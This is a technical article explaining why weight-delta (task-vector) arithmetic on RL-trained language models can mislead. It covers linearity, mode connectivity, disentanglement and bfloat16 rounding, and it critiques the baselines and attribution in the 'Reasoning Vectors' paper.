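# Where task-vector arithmetic on RL-trained models misleads

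## What is an RL weight delta, and what does arithmetic on it assume?

A weight delta is the entry-by-entry difference between a neural network's weights after some training and its weights before. Researchers also call it a task vector. Anyone who can download both versions of the model can compute the delta. It has the same shape as the model's weights, so they can also multiply it by a number and add it to another model of the same architecture, with no further training. People use this arithmetic to combine the skills of several models, transfer a skill to a newer model, or remove an unwanted behaviour. If reinforcement learning (RL) is the only training between the two versions, the difference is an RL delta.

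Adding and subtracting weight deltas is easy and exact, but the resulting model's behaviour depends on assumptions that few users of the method test.

### Models and training stages

A language model takes text as input and computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine this computation. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training.

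Training begins with next-token prediction on a very large body of text, and the resulting checkpoint is the base model. A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might carry on with more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes this by training the model to imitate given answers, token by token.

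In RL, the model learns from answers it writes itself instead of copying answers it is given. Each answer receives a score, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a second network trained on human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, a program checks the answer instead, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution.

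Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a widely used RL algorithm for language models. The model samples a group of answers to one question, and each answer's reward r becomes an advantage:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If one of four answers is right, its advantage is about +1.73 and each wrong answer's is about −0.58. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the rewards on that question don't change the model. The original run sampled 64 answers per question.

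Developers chain these stages together, so what a delta contains depends on which checkpoints are subtracted. The DeepSeekMath family has a base model, an "Instruct" model made from it by SFT, and an "RL" model made from the Instruct model by GRPO. Subtracting the Instruct weights from the RL weights gives an RL delta, while subtracting the base weights gives a delta that also includes the SFT changes. A chat vector, meaning a chat model's weights minus its base model's, usually includes both SFT and RL changes too. "Reasoning vector" is a looser label for any delta said to carry reasoning skill, and some reasoning vectors come from SFT on written-out reasoning, with no RL between the two checkpoints.

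### The four operations

Write θ₀ for the weights before training, θ₁ for the weights after, and τ = θ₁ − θ₀ for the delta.

Scaling multiplies the delta by a number s, the scale, and gives the weights θ₀ + sτ. At s = 0.5 these weights are halfway between the two checkpoints, and at s = 2 they are twice as far from θ₀ as the trained model, in the same direction.

Merging adds several scaled deltas to the starting weights they share, which for two deltas gives θ₀ + s₁τ₁ + s₂τ₂. Averaging two trained models is the case where s₁ and s₂ are both one half.

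Transplanting adds the delta to a model it did not come from, giving φ + sτ, where φ is the recipient. The model that supplied the delta is the donor.

Researchers subtract the scaled delta from the starting weights, θ₀ − sτ, to try to remove what the training taught. They can also subtract it from a third model that shows the unwanted behaviour.

*Editing models with task arithmetic* (Ilharco et al., 2022) introduced the idea in this form. It reported that adding deltas could improve a model on several tasks at once, and that subtracting a delta made a model worse at the task that delta came from. It also reported that, for four tasks related as "A is to B as C is to D", combining the deltas from three of them improved a model on the fourth, with no training data from the fourth.

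Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, reran the addition and subtraction tests on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using eight image-classification tasks such as car models and traffic signs. On the smallest CLIP model, adding all eight deltas raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%. Subtracting one delta at a time cut accuracy on the target task from 48.4% to 24.0% on average, while accuracy on a control task, ImageNet, fell from 63.4% to 60.7%. These older results explain why people expected the arithmetic to work on language models after RL, but they are not evidence that it does, because they cover only supervised deltas on image classifiers.

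### A small change acts almost linearly

Let f(x; θ) be one output of the model on input x, say the score of one token. If f is smooth, then

f(x; θ₀ + sτ) = f(x; θ₀) + s τ·∇f(x; θ₀) + R, with |R| ≤ ½ M s² ‖τ‖²

The gradient ∇f is how much the output changes per unit change in each weight, ‖τ‖ is the length of the delta, and M bounds the curvature of f along the path. The middle term is useful because it grows in proportion to the scale s. The bound on the remainder R grows with s², so doubling s doubles the middle term but quadruples the bound on the error. Flipping the sign of s flips the sign of the middle term, but the s² part of R keeps its sign. Subtracting the delta therefore has the opposite effect of adding it only while R is negligible.

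RL deltas tend to be short, which makes them look like good candidates for arithmetic, but curvature can still be high along a short delta. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in sequence, once with GRPO and once with evolution strategies, which perturbs the weights at random and moves them towards the perturbations that earned more reward. The length of the GRPO delta grew from 1.00 after one task to 1.84 after four, while that of the evolution strategies delta grew from 87 to 173. Yet accuracy dropped quickly once the scale along the GRPO direction passed 1.

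Token scores also affect benchmark accuracy only indirectly. A model picks each token from its scores, each token affects the ones after it, and the benchmark grades only the final answer, so accuracy can jump even when the scores shift smoothly.

### The straight line between the models is passable

Averaging two models puts the result on the straight line between them, and nothing in ordinary training makes the models on that line any good. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave the test its usual form. With E for error and a running from 0 to 1,

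barrier = max E(aθ_A + (1 − a)θ_B) − ½ [E(θ_A) + E(θ_B)]

Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is about zero; Frankle and colleagues counted any barrier under 2%. They trained pairs of image classifiers from the same random start, varying only the order of the training images and the random changes made to them. For all but the smallest network, error on the straight line between the two models rose to the level of guessing. Pairs were connected if they trained as a single network for long enough before splitting, which took the first 3% of training for ResNet-20 and 20% for the larger ResNet-50.

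Models fine-tuned from one base share far more history than that. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) treats this as a reason to expect connectivity, but not a guarantee. The evidence from reward-based training is mixed. Hoy and colleagues found no barrier between their GRPO and evolution-strategies models. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compared methods related to RL that learn from a fixed set of answers instead of fresh samples. It found no barrier on the path from SFT to an offline version of GRPO, but a sharp one past the midpoint of the path from a method called RIFT to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The size of that barrier is uncertain because the measure penalised the DPO model for writing longer answers.

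Connectivity is also a weaker guarantee than it seems. The barrier formula suits two models trained on the same task, whose errors are about equal. If one model scores 80% on a task and the other 40%, the barrier is at least 20 points even on a perfectly smooth path, because the maximum error on the path is at least the worse model's error. Hoy and colleagues instead compared the accuracy at each point on the path with a straight line between the two models' accuracies. A midpoint at 60% passes this looser test, even though it has lost half of the better model's lead. Both tests cover only the line between the two models. The midpoint of that line is θ₀ + ½τ₁ + ½τ₂, but adding both deltas at full scale gives a model twice as far from θ₀, which neither test covers.

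### Each delta minds its own inputs

For full addition the relevant property is weight disentanglement, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues defined. Give each task t its own set of inputs Dₜ, with no overlap between the sets. A model is disentangled for a collection of deltas if, over the range of scales in use,

f(x; θ₀ + Σ sₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀ + sᵢτᵢ) when x is in Dᵢ

f(x; θ₀ + Σ sₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀) when x is in none of the sets

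Suppose someone merges a delta from RL on mathematics with one from RL on code. On a mathematics problem, the merged model must give the output of the mathematics-only model, and on a request for a poem, it must give the output of the starting checkpoint. This is a strong requirement, and it fits reasoning deltas badly because the people who add them usually want the skill to carry over to many kinds of prompt, which leaves practically no separate input sets.

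Disentanglement does not require the near-linearity of the expansion above. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues applied the same eight deltas to a purely linear approximation of CLIP, average accuracy after addition was 57.1%, compared with 71.4% for the real model. Addition therefore worked in the real model even though its accuracy depended partly on nonlinearity. They also compared each merged model's predictions with those of the matching single-delta model. The predictions rarely differed close to θ₀, but differed more often once the scales exceeded 1.

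The definition of disentanglement describes the desired outcome without explaining why a model would achieve it, as Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*. For two tasks, they use the first-order approximation to reduce the definition to the condition that τ₂·∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for every x in D₁, meaning that the second delta has no first-order effect on the model's outputs for the first task's inputs. The full expansion also has a cross term τ₁·Hτ₂, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, so two deltas can satisfy this condition and still interfere. Liu and colleagues prove that the condition holds if the tasks rely on separate internal features, but concede that real models rarely keep those features separate.

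Checking whether two deltas are nearly orthogonal is a popular shortcut, but orthogonality is weak evidence that they do different things. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies roughly orthogonal task subspaces as the assumption behind adding deltas. However, the GRPO and evolution-strategies deltas of Hoy and colleagues were nearly orthogonal even though both came from training on the same tasks.

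### The same weight does the same job

Transplanting a delta also requires the donor and recipient to have their hidden units in the same order. If a layer has two hidden units and we swap them, along with all the weights leading into and out of each, the network still computes the same function, but its weights are in a different order. A delta that strengthens unit 1 in the donor will then strengthen what was originally unit 2 in the swapped copy.

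Separately trained networks need not arrange their hidden units in the same order. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), linear mode connectivity typically fails on raw weights but often appears once researchers account for such symmetries. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) aligns independently trained models before interpolating between them. Ordinary delta arithmetic skips this alignment, and if the shapes match, the addition runs without an error even when the weights don't correspond.

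Models descended from one base inherit the same ordering of hidden units, which makes it much safer to transplant a delta between them. Such a transplant is equivalent to merging. If the recipient is φ = θ₀ + σ, where σ is the delta from its own training, then φ + τ = θ₀ + σ + τ, so disentanglement matters again. If the recipient had a separate pretraining run, as can happen when a chat vector is added to a new base, its hidden units may not correspond to the donor's.

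| Operation | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Scaling | Near-linearity, if the effect is to follow the scale. Between 0 and 1, the model keeps working if accuracy along the line never falls below the worse of the two ends. |
| Averaging trained models | Linear mode connectivity between them |
| Adding several deltas | Disentanglement at the scales in use |
| Transplanting | Same weight, same job; also disentanglement from the recipient's own training |
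| Subtracting | Near-linearity on the target behaviour, so that a change of sign reverses the effect; disentanglement for everything else |

### Why one good score proves little

One result in this field comes with a guarantee. Add a delta back to its own starting checkpoint at scale 1:

τ = θ₁ − θ₀

θ₀ + 1·τ = θ₀ + (θ₁ − θ₀)

θ₀ + 1·τ = θ₁

Adding the delta back to the base checkpoint used to compute it recovers the trained model, with all its scores. In exact arithmetic, this works for any two lists of numbers of equal length, even the weights of two unrelated networks, so it requires none of the assumptions above. Restoring reasoning to that checkpoint with a "reasoning vector" is therefore not evidence that those assumptions hold.

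A good score after a real merge or transplant is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the net effect on one set of prompts was favourable. Disentanglement is a claim about outputs on every other set as well. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues stress that it is separate from performance, since a model can be disentangled and still be bad at a task. The reverse also happens, because interference from the second delta can raise a merged model's score on mathematics.

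Two models can score about the same on a task they were trained on and still change differently on other tasks. After training on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the GRPO model of Hoy and colleagues reached 74.5% and their evolution-strategies model reached 75.1%. By the end of all four training tasks, the GRPO model had gained 0.8 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the evolution-strategies model had lost 3.7. On a test of instruction following, the GRPO model had lost 1.3 points and the evolution-strategies model had gained 2.2.

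Weight deltas that work individually can fail when added together, as happened in networks with no pretraining. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained image classifiers from random weights, one for each of the eight tasks. With the smallest architecture, the classifiers averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks. Adding a single delta to its random starting weights restores that classifier exactly, but adding all eight gave an average accuracy of 5.5%, compared with 5.3% for the untrained network.

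## How do sparse updates and number rounding affect the arithmetic?

The formulas for adding and scaling deltas treat weights as exact numbers, but saved checkpoints hold rounded ones. RL changes most weights by so little that the rounding matters. Rounding accounts for much of the best-known finding about RL deltas, which is that most of their entries are zero. It can also erase part of a scaled delta when a merged model is saved.

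### Most entries of an RL delta are zero

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after RL. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were identical in both, which they summarise as RL changing 5% to 30% of a model. SFT left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged. Six of their ten RL model pairs used preference methods such as DPO, which learn from a fixed set of answers. The other four models learned from answers they generated during training. Among these four, the GRPO stage of DeepSeekMath left the fewest weights unchanged, at 68.5%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with more than 8,000 steps of RL straight from a base model, left the most, at 86.0%.

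The set of weights that a delta changes is its support. In these models the support covers a similar share of nearly every weight matrix, and only the normalisation layers barely change. Supports from different runs on one base also overlap more than chance would predict, which matters when people merge the deltas. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, against 37% by chance. When the seed, dataset and algorithm all differed, 59% of the weights that DPO changed also changed under PRIME, an RL method that rewards intermediate steps, against 23% by chance.

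SFT can also produce sparse updates. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on correct answers the model itself had written left 91% of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. They conclude that the main cause of sparsity is training on text the model already finds likely.

A sparse delta may still be harmful. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measurement that predicts how much old ability a model loses in fine-tuning. The best predictor was how far the model's output probabilities had moved on the new task. Neither the size nor the sparsity of the weight change predicted the loss consistently, so control tasks are still needed when a delta is sparse.

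### bfloat16 rounds small changes away

Most public checkpoints use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with 7 bits for the fraction. It has 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values doubles at every power of two. For a weight w with 2^e ≤ |w| < 2^(e+1),

gap = 2^(e−7)

If a weight starts on a bfloat16 value and moves by less than half the gap to the next one, saving it in bfloat16 rounds it back to its starting value. Half the gap is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) uses 1/256 as the rule of thumb.

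They trained five models with GRPO and found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% also kept the same bfloat16 value from one step to the next. This is because Adam, the standard optimiser, rescales gradients so that each update is usually about as large as the learning rate, here 0.000003. They estimate that a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 such updates in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changes.

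*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the same updates to a 30-billion-parameter model in several number formats. A GRPO update changed 99.5% of the weights in 32-bit format but only 0.6% in bfloat16. It changed 2.4% in FP16, which has three more fraction bits than bfloat16, and 0.07% in FP8, a coarser 8-bit format.

Whether the hidden changes are kept depends on the training software. Standard software keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, where small updates add up until they change the bfloat16 value. If the software stores the weights only in bfloat16, updates too small to change the stored value are lost at every step. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports this problem in fine-tuning experiments without RL, where 77% to 98% of the weights never changed and the runs had to be repeated with 32-bit storage.

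Even with a master copy, rounding removes small net changes from the saved delta. A rough estimate assumes 1,200 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001, a typical scale for an RL run. A weight that every update pushes the same way moves by 0.0012, which is about ten gaps for a weight of 0.02. If the updates push it up and down at random, it ends up about √1200 × 0.000001 = 0.000035 from its start. That is less than half a gap, so the saved delta has a zero there despite the 1,200 updates.

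Mukherjee and colleagues describe about 70% of the weights in their PRIME run as untouched throughout training. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *The Path Not Taken*, because most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They also cite, as do Miahi and Belilovsky, a result from Shenfeld and colleagues that sparsity largely or entirely disappears with 32-bit training. Most of the weights that stayed the same in the saved file were moving during training.

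Rounding doesn't affect how well the RL model itself runs, because in standard training the model computes its answers from the bfloat16 copy, so the rewards it earned came from the rounded weights. Rounding does affect arithmetic on the saved weights. When a weight's true change is too small to survive rounding, it is saved as zero, and tripling it still gives zero, even though tripling the true change could have pushed the weight past the rounding threshold.

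### A worked example

This derivation uses only the gap formula and ordinary rounding to the nearest value. The weight 0.02 lies between 2^−6 and 2^−5, so its gap is 2^−13, or 0.000122. Suppose RL moved the weight by exactly one gap, the smallest change a bfloat16 checkpoint can record there. Someone then averages this model with two others that left the weight alone, which multiplies the change by 1/3:

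0.000122 × 1/3 = 0.000041

half a gap = 0.000061

Since the change of 0.000041 is less than half the gap between neighboring bfloat16 values, saving the merged model in bfloat16 rounds the weight back to its old value. This loss is in addition to signal dilution, the shrinking of changes that averaging causes even without rounding.

Larger changes survive, but not in proportion. At a scale of 1/3, a two-gap change should shrink to 0.67 of a gap, but it rounds up to one gap, 50% more than intended. A one-gap change vanishes at scales below 1/2 and keeps its full size above that. At 1/2, it lands midway between two bfloat16 values. The usual rule for ties picks the value whose last bit is zero, so about half of these changes vanish and the rest survive at full size.

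Rounding can erase the change even at scale 1 if the recipient has larger weights. The table shows the result of adding the same change of 0.000122 to recipient weights of different sizes.

| Recipient's weight | Gap | Saved change at scale 1 | Saved change at scale 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000061 | 0.000122 | 0.000061 |
| 0.02 | 0.000122 | 0.000122 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.000244 | 0 or 0.000244 (a tie) | 0 |
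| 0.07 | 0.000488 | 0 | 0 |

Models fine-tuned from the same base rarely differ this much at any one weight. A delta moved between them at scale 1 is nearly always a whole multiple of the gap between representable numbers at the recipient's weight, so rounding doesn't change it. Rounding loss at scale 1 is mainly a risk when the recipient had its own pretraining run.

The order of operations also matters. If three deltas each raise the 0.02 weight by one gap, averaging the three models should raise it by one gap too. This happens if the software adds all three scaled changes before rounding. If it rounds to bfloat16 after each addition, all three changes are lost, because each is only a third of a gap and rounds to zero.

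### The usual cut-off for "unchanged" misses real changes

Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. A fixed cut-off suits bfloat16 badly because the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values depends on the size of the weight. For weights between 2^−10 and 2^−9 (about 0.001 to 0.002), the gap is 2^−17, or about 0.0000076. A one-gap change to any weight below about 0.002 therefore counts as no change, as does a two-gap change to any weight below about 0.001.

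At least one weight in twenty is that small in all five models whose weights Miahi and Belilovsky measured. The effect on a sparsity figure can be much larger than this share suggests, because the bfloat16 values of small weights change most easily. Mukherjee and colleagues give figures for several cut-offs in their appendix. For Eurus-7b-kto, trained with a preference method called KTO, the unchanged share is 71.8% with a cut-off near zero and 96.0% with the usual one, so the usual cut-off counts about six in seven changed weights as unchanged. For a Mistral model trained with PPO, an older RL algorithm, the share rises from 52.5% to 80.8%. For DeepSeekMath, it rises only from 68.1% to 68.5%.

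Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed cut-off with a relative one that, for bfloat16, amounts to checking whether the stored bits are identical. On a newer set of models, RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. RL still changed fewer weights than SFT, but "5% to 30%" is not a general figure for RL. More than 3,000 RL steps on mixed tasks changed over 60% of one model's stored weights. Deleting entries below 0.00001 from a delta may remove some of the changes RL made.

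### The base model helps decide where changes appear

Singular value decomposition writes any weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one pattern v in the layer's input and produces one pattern u in its output, with strength σ. The patterns of the strongest pieces are the principal directions. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from only its strongest pieces and called the largest entries of the result the principal weights. RL changed the principal weights less often than expected by chance, and it changed small weights more often.

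Their explanation has three parts, which they call gates. First, RL trains the model on its own answers, which limits how far each step can move the output probabilities and therefore the weights. Second, the structure of the pretrained model steers the step away from the principal directions, where small changes have large effects. Third, rounding to bfloat16 hides the smallest changes, so a bias in where the weights move looks like sparsity. The proofs bound how far a step can move the weights and rotate the principal directions, but the claim that RL avoids those directions rests mostly on experiments.

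Zhu and colleagues rotated parts of two layers, which changed the individual weights but not what the network computed, and then repeated the RL training. In those layers, the positions changed by the two runs overlapped no more than expected by chance, while the overlap stayed high elsewhere. They also ran RL on half the weights at a time. Training only the principal half gave an average of 53.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.4% for the other half and 57.4% for all weights.

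It is hard to tell how much of this comes from steering and how much from rounding. A large weight needs a large change before its bfloat16 value moves. Even if RL moved every weight equally, the saved delta would miss the changes to many principal weights, because they tend to be large. The rotation experiment doesn't settle the question, since rotating a matrix also changes the sizes of its entries. Zhu and colleagues argue that precision alone cannot explain the sparsity, because their software accumulates updates in 32 bits. That is a fair point about training, but they still located the changes by comparing bfloat16 values.

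The base model strongly influences the support of an RL update, meaning the set of weights it changes. Two RL runs from the same base can change many of the same weights because those weights are small, or easy to move, in both. Overlapping support is therefore weak evidence that the runs learned the same skill.

### Full rank and one dominant direction are compatible

The rank of a matrix is the number of pieces with non-zero strength in its decomposition. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the update matrices in four models had average ranks of 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. A sparse delta can have such a high rank. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has full rank, though only 0.1% of its entries are non-zero.

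*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a model built with only the strongest direction of each update matrix reasons about as well as the fully trained one, and calls this the dominance of the rank-1 subspace. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) repeats the finding.

Rank is the number of pieces in an update, regardless of their strength, so both results can be true. An update with one piece of strength 10 and 99 of strength 1 has rank 100, yet the strongest piece accounts for 100 of the 199 units of squared strength, or about half. Altaf measured a milder version of this in an SFT update, not an RL one. About 97% of its pieces were at least 1% as strong as the top piece, almost as many as in random noise. The top piece accounted for 4.2% of the squared strength, compared with 0.6% for noise.

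Rounding can also inflate the rank. It shifts each entry by a slightly different amount, and these errors add many weak components. Altaf estimates that the errors may account for much of the measured rank in the DPO and RL stages of OLMo 2, a small open model.

The single-direction result also depends on a rescaling step. Both papers multiply the strongest piece until it is as long as the whole update. If that piece holds a share p of the update's squared length, the factor is 1/√p. Altaf's 4.2%, used only as an illustration, would give a factor of 4.9. The test shows that the strongest piece can be enough when amplified, but not whether it would be enough at its original size. This matters for methods that transfer only the leading direction and for methods that extrapolate along it.

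### What precision to compute and save in

Subtracting one bfloat16 checkpoint from another usually introduces no rounding error, because bfloat16 can hold the difference between two numbers exactly when they have the same sign and neither is more than twice the size of the other. The error comes later, when the software adds a small change to a much larger weight and rounds the sum.

The remedy is to convert every checkpoint to 32-bit numbers first, do all the scaling and adding there, and save the result in 32 bits. This doubles the file size, from about 14 GB to 28 GB for a model with 7 billion weights. Loading the file in bfloat16 rounds the weights again, so an evaluation meant to test the arithmetic should also run in 32 bits.

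If the merged model has to run in bfloat16, it should be rounded only once, at the end. Comparing the rounded weights with the recipient's bit by bit then shows how many of the weights changed by the delta still differ. The benchmark scores should come from this rounded file, because it is the model people will use. It remains unclear how much accuracy a typical merge loses to rounding, because Zhu and colleagues studied training, while two other groups, Miahi and Belilovsky and Hu and colleagues, studied how to send updated weights between machines.

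A delta computed from bfloat16 releases leaves out every change that was still too small to alter the donor's rounded weights when training stopped. Saving in 32 bits cannot recover those changes, because only the developer who ran the RL has the master copy.

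## Does the difference between two checkpoints isolate what RL taught?

Subtraction isolates an RL update only if the subtracted checkpoint is the one RL started from. Published "reasoning vectors" are often computed by subtracting a different model, so the difference includes other training. Even with the right checkpoint, the difference includes everything that changed during RL, including formatting and style habits.

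### Subtracting an SFT model from a GRPO model

Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, took pairs of public Qwen2.5 checkpoints at two sizes, 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. One checkpoint in each pair had SFT on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The other had GRPO on the same questions. They computed

v = θ_GRPO − θ_SFT

and added v at scale 1 to Qwen2.5-Instruct, Qwen's official chat model. Both donors had learned from the same data, so they expected the subtraction to cancel that shared knowledge and leave the reasoning skill that RL had added.

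Whether the difference between the two checkpoints isolates what RL taught depends on where the GRPO run started, and the paper describes that starting point in two ways. The abstract describes two identically initialized models, one fine-tuned with SFT and the other with GRPO, which suggests separate runs from the same base. But the experimental setup describes the GRPO model as "further trained" on the same data, and a diagram shows RL starting from the SFT model.

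Write θ₀ for the base and s for the SFT delta. If GRPO started from the SFT model and changed its weights by r, then

v = (θ₀ + s + r) − (θ₀ + s) = r

and v is an RL delta. If GRPO started from the base and changed its weights by g, then

v = (θ₀ + g) − (θ₀ + s) = g − s

Adding this second v to a recipient φ gives φ + g − s, which adds the RL delta and subtracts an SFT delta. Changes common to both runs cancel, as Zbeeb and colleagues intended, but changes that only SFT made stay in v with their sign reversed. If imitating GSM8K's written solutions makes a chat model worse, moving its weights in the opposite direction could raise its score even if RL contributed nothing.

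The SFT part could easily be larger. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that SFT makes much larger weight updates than RL. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), 93% of weights changed by more than 0.00001 under SFT, compared with about 20% under RL. If s were five times as long as g and at right angles to it, s would account for 25/26, or about 96%, of the squared length of v.

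The checkpoint files could show which description is right. RL leaves many stored weights unchanged, while SFT changes most of them. So a large share of the entries in v should be exactly zero if GRPO started from the SFT model, and almost none should be if the two runs were separate. Zbeeb and colleagues don't report how many entries are zero.

### What the reasoning vector did to the scores

The table gives the main results as percentages, each from a single run. HumanEval contains short Python programming tasks, HumanEval+ checks the solutions more strictly, SciQ has multiple-choice science questions, and BigBenchHard covers logic and symbol manipulation. The prefix is the instruction "Think step by step".

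| Test | Size | Instruct model | With vector | With vector and prefix | GRPO donor with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.5B | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 46.8 |
| GSM8K | 7B | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 | 57.3 |
| HumanEval | 1.5B | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 51.8 |
| HumanEval | 7B | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 1.5B | 51.2 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 49.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 7B | 71.3 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
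| SciQ | 1.5B | 25.6 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 25.8 |
| SciQ | 7B | 39.6 | 38.1 | 41.3 | 37.0 |
| BigBenchHard | 1.5B | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 16.7 |
| BigBenchHard | 7B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 28.2 |

The gains in the abstract, such as 4.9 points on GSM8K, are the merged model's scores with the prefix minus the Instruct model's scores without it. Those gains therefore combine the effects of the vector and the prefix, and Zbeeb and colleagues give no score for the Instruct model with the prefix alone. Without the prefix, the vector added 2.6 points on GSM8K for the smaller model and 3.6 for the larger.

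Subtracting the vector from the 1.5B model cut its GSM8K score to 33.4%, a loss of nearly 12 points. Zbeeb and colleagues describe addition and subtraction as symmetric, but addition gained only about 3 points. The subtraction run also used the prefix, while its baseline did not. With the prefix, the model scores 50.0% after addition and 33.4% after subtraction. The two effects would be equal only if the unmodified model scored 41.7% with the prefix, which would mean the prefix hurt it. If the prefix instead helped it by 2.3 points, as it helped the merged model, addition would gain 2.6 points and subtraction would lose 14.0. If v is g − s, the subtraction run also added a full SFT delta to the model, which could have caused much of the loss by itself.

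The test of different scales lacks the same baseline. The 1.5B model scored 47.2% on GSM8K at scale 0.5, 50.0% at 1 and 48.1% at 1.5. Zbeeb and colleagues also tried a scale of 2 but don't report its score. They conclude that the vector is naturally well calibrated at scale 1. The 50.0% matches the run with the prefix, so the fair comparison at scale 0 is the model with the prefix but without the vector. If that missing score is near 47.4%, adding half the vector did not improve accuracy.

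It is also unclear what skills the donors had that their vectors could transfer. With the prefix, the 1.5B GRPO donor scored only 1.7 points higher than the unprefixed Instruct model on GSM8K and 3.1 points lower on HumanEval. Adding the vector still raised the Instruct model's HumanEval score. The paper doesn't list separate scores for the SFT donor, so readers can't tell how large the gap between the two donors was.

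The recipient in the subtraction test must have been a different model from the SFT donor, provided the test settings were the same. Adding v to the SFT donor at scale 1 would rebuild the GRPO donor, which scored 46.8% with the prefix, but the merged model scored 50.0%. The table labels the 45.1% row "SFT Baseline", which could be misread as meaning the SFT donor.

### The baselines are far below Qwen's own scores

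The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives GSM8K scores of 73.2% for the unmodified 1.5B Instruct model and 91.6% for the 7B, much higher than the 45.1% and 55.3% that Zbeeb and colleagues measured. Their best merged 7B model scored 60.3%, which is 31 points below the published score of the model they were trying to improve. On HumanEval, the published and measured scores for the unmodified models are closer, at 61.6% and 54.9% for the 1.5B model and 84.8% and 76.8% for the 7B.

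Different prompts and rules for extracting answers can cause gaps like this. A model may solve a problem and still get no credit because the test software can't find its final answer. If the software was missing correct answers on this scale, a vector that made answers easier to find could raise the score by several points without improving the reasoning. Zbeeb and colleagues observe in an appendix that outputs were formatted more consistently after they added the vector.

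BigBenchHard, which shows the largest gain, looks like a case of this. Zbeeb and colleagues used five of its tasks, with 250 problems each. Two tasks offer seven choices, one offers four, and the other two need a free-form answer. Guessing would score about (14.3 + 14.3 + 25 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 10.7%. The 1.5B Instruct model scored 6.7%, so it often failed to give an answer that counted. Qwen reports 45.1% for the 1.5B base model, though on the full benchmark and with three worked examples in the prompt. At 7B, where the starting score was well above guessing, the vector added only 0.9 points. SciQ has four choices per question, so the 1.5B model's 25.6% is about what guessing would score.

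Zbeeb and colleagues tried to rule out superficial explanations by testing on three altered versions of GSM8K, which had harder numbers, added noise or shuffled sentences. The vector alone added 2.6 to 3.7 points on these, but a formatting improvement would carry over to them too. They also found that a vector from RL on code raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.1 points, which is equally consistent with a general reasoning skill and a general output habit.

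The paper's worked example is weaker still. It presents the merged model's answer of 294 to a problem about a fellowship programme as correct. In the problem, a subset of the 240 Stage 2 failures may submit portfolios. The merged model instead takes a ninth of 360, although the printed problem never mentions a ninth.

Adding this difference to a related chat model raised nine of ten scores without the prefix, and did so at two model sizes, so a systematic effect in this test setup is plausible. To attribute the effect to RL, someone would have to add g and −s separately. Attributing it to reasoning would require counting how many answers the software failed to read before and after the difference was added.

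The recipient had also already been through RL. Qwen's developers trained the Instruct models with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO. The experiment therefore can't show how the vector would affect a model without RL training.

### Separating the RL update from older differences

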